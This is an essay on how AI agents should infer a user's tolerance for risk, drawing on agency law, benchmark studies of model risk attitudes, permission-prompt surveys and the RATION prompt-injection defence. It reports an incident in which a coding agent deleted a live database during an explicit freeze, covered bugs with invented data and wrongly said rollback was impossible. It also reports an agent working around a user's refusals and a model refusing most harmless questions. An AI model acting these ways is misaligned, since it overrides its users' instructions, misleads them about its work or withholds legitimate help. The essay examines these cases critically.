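People have less reason to be cautious about money when they can repeat a bet many times. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse. Someone who could take the bet 100 times would gain $12,500 on average and have only about a 7 per cent chance of losing money overall. An agent that makes many small, independent decisions may therefore reasonably be close to risk-neutral, provided the person it acts for can afford a run of losses. The same reasoning doesn't apply to avalanche risk, because good days in the mountains can't make up for a fatal one.

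### The risk attitudes that models show by default

If nobody sets a default risk attitude, the agent will have whatever attitude its language model acquired in training. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average. They looked for the guaranteed amount at which each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 rather than 10 because the offers were in whole tokens, and a lower figure means more caution. In one version the model chose for itself, and in another it estimated what a human user would want.

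| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which is not in the table, were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. The other four made no meaningful distinction. In a well-known set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 per cent of people were risk-averse, so a risk-neutral agent would take more risk than most of its users want. Buchak considers taking too much risk for someone a worse error than taking too little.

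Newer models are generally closer to risk neutrality than older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this to newer models more often calculating the average payoff and acting on it. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but more often chose based on the details of the situation instead.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a steady fund and a riskier one with a higher average return. In a sample response, Opus 5 chose the steady fund and gave as one reason that the risk would fall on "beneficiaries who did not consent to it". Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Opus 5's choices were less stable than those of three other leading models when the researchers changed only the wording or layout of the question. The researchers left its successor, Opus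 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused so many of the questions, including 69 per cent of those about a human's tokens.

Agents can also become more cautious as the stakes grow. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 per cent of the average payoff for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10 per cent to about 24 per cent. An agent that a user tries out with $1,000 may therefore behave differently with her retirement savings. Her satisfaction with the trial is weak evidence that she would accept the risks it takes with the larger sum, so she would need to approve those separately.

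## Software agents working inside their user's systems

Coding agents edit files, run commands and change databases on systems that their users depend on. Suppose a developer releases untested code every week, and each release has a 2 per cent chance of taking her company's website down for an hour. An AI agent working on the same system notices that restructuring a database table would speed up the site, but the change has a 2 per cent chance of permanently destroying customer records. The agent could reason that she already takes 2 per cent risks on this system every week, and go ahead without asking.

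This agent has a better argument than one that infers from a person's skiing that she would accept risk in shares, because its user gave it a job on this system and couldn't have specified every step in advance. Agency law, which governs people who act for others (their principals), has a doctrine for incomplete instructions that allows some inference from a principal's conduct.

### Implied authority

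Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that she wants it to act that way. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call this implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares an agent's authority to a program's specification and presents implied authority as the law's way of handling gaps in it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will need similar discretion.

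Two examples show how far implied authority reaches. Both involve arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a ruling that bound homeowners to a clause printed on packs of roof shingles, because the roofers they hired opened the packs. Accepting the maker's terms was part of buying and fitting the shingles. In Open Casebook's example, Paul asks Adam to buy some rare gaming books, and the seller's contract would send Paul's old claims over school bullying to arbitration. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase contract for Paul but not this one, because the clause has nothing to do with buying books.

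By the same test, restructuring the table is incidental to the task if the developer asks for a feature that can't work without the new table, but not if she asks for a new logo, no matter how much faster the change would make the site. According to a comment on section 2.02, an agent may also assume the principal wants it to proceed in the "usual and ordinary way". For a change that could destroy records, the usual way includes making a backup first.

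A person's past conduct can also show what they have authorised. Casebriefs' *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* summarises a 1990 case about a Kentucky church that hired Bill Hogan several times to paint. On one job he hired his brother Sam, who was injured and claimed workers' compensation from the church. The court held that Hogan had implied authority to hire a helper, partly because the church had let him do so before. Hall Approved's *Bronson's v. Chappell* covers an 1871 US Supreme Court decision, which similarly held that someone who lets another person act for him without objecting is bound as if he had formally authorised it.

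In both cases the principal had accepted something the agent did. If the developer had watched her agent restructure tables for months without objecting, the agent would have some evidence that it could do so again. But her untested releases are her own acts, and they show what she does when she has written the code, can choose the moment and can stay at her desk in case something breaks. If she is an employee, they may not even show what her employer, who owns the database, would allow.

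DeMott's *Ratification* explains that a principal can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which binds her as if the agent had had authority all along. A developer who discovers the new table and keeps it has ratified that change, but she hasn't authorised the next one. Under the Restatement, authority can also end without her saying so, if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude she would no longer agree. This might happen when a test site acquires paying customers.

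*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that these rules apply to software only by analogy. A human agent who overspends by $50 without authority may have to pay the difference, but a program has no money. The remedies also work better for contracts than for data, because a court can refuse to enforce an unauthorized purchase but can't restore a deleted table. Under European law, for example, a purchase beyond an agent's authority generally doesn't bind the user (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who's Consenting?*).

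### The same odds with different losses

Suppose an hour's outage costs the developer's company $500 and losing the customer records would cost $200,000.

| Act | What may go wrong | Chance | Cost if it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her untested release | An hour's outage | 2% | $500 | $10 |
| The database change, with no backup | Permanent loss of records | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
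| The database change, with a backup that restores everything in an hour | An hour's outage | 2% | $500 | $10 |

The release and the unprotected change are equally likely to fail, but the expected loss from the change is 400 times as great. The change would need a failure rate of one in 20,000 to match the release's expected loss. Even then, the risks would differ because she can recover from an outage by restoring the old code, which may be why she has never bothered with tests. The agent can't infer from a record of only reversible failures whether she would risk an irreversible one.

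A backup turns the agent's risk into the kind she already takes, as long as the backup works. If it has a one in 50 chance of failing when she needs it, a 0.04 per cent chance of permanent loss remains, which costs $80 on average and brings the total to about $90. The agent should therefore test restoring the backup before it changes the table.

### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies, even though he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent then told him he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's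 chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases.

Lemkin had accepted a good deal of risk. He was letting an agent write and run code with little review, and he carried on after finding that it covered up bugs with invented data. Judged only by his conduct, he would have seemed very tolerant of mistakes. But he had also given an express instruction, and because an agent has a duty to obey its principal's lawful instructions, his habits could not imply authority to do what he had just forbidden.

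Without the freeze, the question would have been harder, but his way of working would still have shown only that he would put up with bugs he could fix in an experimental application, not with losing the records. The successful rollback doesn't make the deletion a small risk, because he had no assurance beforehand that the rollback would work.

### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, favours a person's autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. It also treats a harm differently if it falls only on people who have consented to the risk. It says that waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, so it encourages Claude to find ways to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices reversible. It calls for special caution before destructive actions, when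 a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It tells models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking the user. Before an action with serious side effects, a model should check that the user accepts them, unless it can be confident that this is unnecessary. It should prefer reversible approaches, such as backing up a file before changing it.

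If the developer tells her agent to release untested code, both documents favour helping her, perhaps after a warning. These provisions cover risks she has asked to take, not other risks of a similar size. OpenAI's exception for confident models leaves some room for inference, though, because an agent might become confident by studying her habits. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how well her past decisions predict her next one.

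### Learning from earlier permissions

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants decided which of their data it could share with various tools, such as whether it could give their passport number to a travel-booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no and ask to be consulted again next time. The researchers then built a predictor of these decisions. It combined a language model, which was given a person's earlier decisions, with a system that used the decisions of similar people.

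| What the predictor did | Correct |
|---|---|
| Predicted with no record of the person's decisions | 66.9% |
| Predicted with decisions from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |
| Predicted with the full record | 85.1% |
| Predicted only the quarter of cases it was most confident about | 94.4% |

About 69 per cent of the decisions in the test were permissions, so a program that granted every request would have beaten the predictor that had no record. The predictor did much better with the full record, but it would still have shared data in 15.2 per cent (about 350) of the 2,319 cases where the person had answered "never".

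The test also left out every answer in which people wanted the assistant to ask them again next time. Across the study's domains, people chose "always" about 34 per cent of the time and "never" about 11 per cent, so the test excluded more than half of their answers. Wu and colleagues therefore tested how well software could predict only the minority of decisions that people were willing to automate.

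People can also give permission by mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would repeat the mistake and still be scored as accurate.

Developers' approvals at work may be even weaker evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

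The same people were much more cautious about some kinds of action than others. Almost all were more willing to grant permission to read than other permissions. Some 69 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23 per cent said they would never allow it. When an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 77 per cent checked the request more carefully. An agent that averaged all their approvals would miss these differences. The participants were self-selected and described their own behaviour, so the true share who approve requests without reading them may be higher.

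Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that a tool shouldn't infer a standing preference from them alone. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One practitioner turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The agent may have applied each "no" to a single command when the practitioner meant to reject the whole approach.

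### The case for asking less

The strongest argument for inferring accepted risk starts from the same findings. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to a company post that Salerno and colleagues cite. If people approve without reading, the prompts give them no real say and make it easy for a company to blame them afterwards. By Simmons's standard, silence counts as consent only if the person knows that someone is asking for it, and approving a prompt without reading it is hardly better than staying silent without that knowledge.

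Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ting Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either having people approve each action or leaving the review to a model. Many participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still made those decisions as the actions came up, when people approve too readily.

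Unnecessary questions also weaken the necessary ones. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer would refuse the database change if she read the request. With five prompts a day she reads 90 per cent of them properly, and with a hundred she reads 20 per cent. (These figures are invented too.) Asking her then prevents an average loss of

0.9 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,800

on a day with five prompts, but only

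0.2 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $400

on a day with a hundred. An agent that settled the other 95 matters by inference would save her time and make her much more likely to stop the change that could destroy the records.

This is a strong argument for inferring her wishes about small, reversible matters, such as which folder to put a file in. It doesn't extend to the database change, because the point of asking less often is to have her attention when it matters. The agent can also avoid some questions, without inferring her attitude to risk, by working on a copy of the system, where mistakes won't endanger the live records. In the survey, 82 per cent of practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled environment.

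### A rule for deciding when to ask

An agent should ask when the chance that the user would object, multiplied by the loss if she does, exceeds the cost of asking. In symbols, it asks when

*q* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that she would object, *L* is the loss she can expect if the agent goes ahead against her wishes, and *c* is the cost of the question. If a question takes five minutes of the developer's time at $120 an hour, *c* is $10.

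| Act | Expected loss | Ask if the chance of an objection is above |
|---|---|---|
| A small untested release | $10 | 100%, so never |
| The database change, with an untested backup | $90 | 11% |
| The database change, with no backup | $4,000 | 0.25% |

Her habit is evidence about *q*, the probability that she would agree, but it can't lower *L*, the loss if she wouldn't. It may give the agent good reason to think that she would probably accept another untested release, and perhaps even the change with a backup. For the unprotected change, the agent would have to be more than 99.75 per cent sure of her agreement before it made sense not to ask. A predictor as accurate as Wu and colleagues' on its most confident cases would be wrong 5.6 per cent of the time, so asking would be worth about $224, more than twenty times what it costs.

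The rule depends on the agent's own estimates of *q* and *L*, so an agent that overlooks a danger will also see no reason to ask about it. The burden of a question should include the attention it takes away from later questions, which is hard to measure. *L* should also be more than the repair bill, because the user has an interest in making the decision herself. If the user has given an express instruction, as Lemkin did, the agent should follow it without any calculation.

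### Small risks that add up

An agent can follow the rule at every step and still expose its user to a risk she would never accept. Suppose each of its routine changes carries a 0.01 per cent chance of losing the records. The expected loss is $20 a change. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer would object, a question is worth $6 and costs $10, so the agent doesn't ask. It makes 20 such changes a day for 250 working days. The chance of losing the records at some point in the year is

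1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39%.

She has never run a risk of that size, and nobody has mentioned it to her. The mistake is to apply the rule to each change separately. If the agent applies it to the whole year, with the same 30 per cent chance of an objection, asking her a single question is worth almost $24,000. The agent should therefore ask her early how much risk of permanent loss she will accept in total. If she says 1 per cent a year, the agent can make about 100 such changes, which is one week's work. After that, it has to make the changes safer or ask her again.

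Limits on single actions don't prevent this kind of accumulation. Rida describes European digital identity wallets that could certify that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. If the limit applied to each purchase rather than to the total, the agent could spend €1,000 in ten purchases without exceeding it.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, built a system that keeps running totals. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Their example is a planted log entry that gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but enough restarts will keep the service offline.

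RATION builds each task's policy from two sources. It takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may transfer in total. It adds an implicit policy, based on records of similar past tasks, that lists the tools the agent may use and sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 would exceed it.

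RATION blocks the call if the agent breaks an explicit limit or tries to use an unlisted tool. If the agent passes a threshold, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. On the hardest of four sets of security tests, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack with RATION than without protection. On the other three, attacks succeeded at most 1.4 per cent of the time.

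Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time on a set of tests called AgentDyn:

| Controls in force | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
| Limits from the user's request | 9.1% |
| The same, plus the list of usual tools | 5.9% |
| The same, plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% |

Checking against the user's request caught most of the problems, and checking against the history of similar tasks caught much of the rest. RATION uses past behaviour to spot unusual runs that are worth stopping to check, but it doesn't treat a usual run as proof that the user accepts its risks.

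It would still need changes before it could keep the developer's risk within 1 per cent a year. Its thresholds count actions and text, so deleting a table counts for no more than correcting a spelling mistake in one. They also reset with each task, and after three warnings a threshold is more than three times its original level. A budget for permanent loss would have to weigh each action by the damage it could do, carry over from one task to the next, and rise only when the developer agreed. If several agents worked on her database, they would have to share one budget, because five agents with a 1 per cent budget each could together expose her to a risk of almost 5 per cent.
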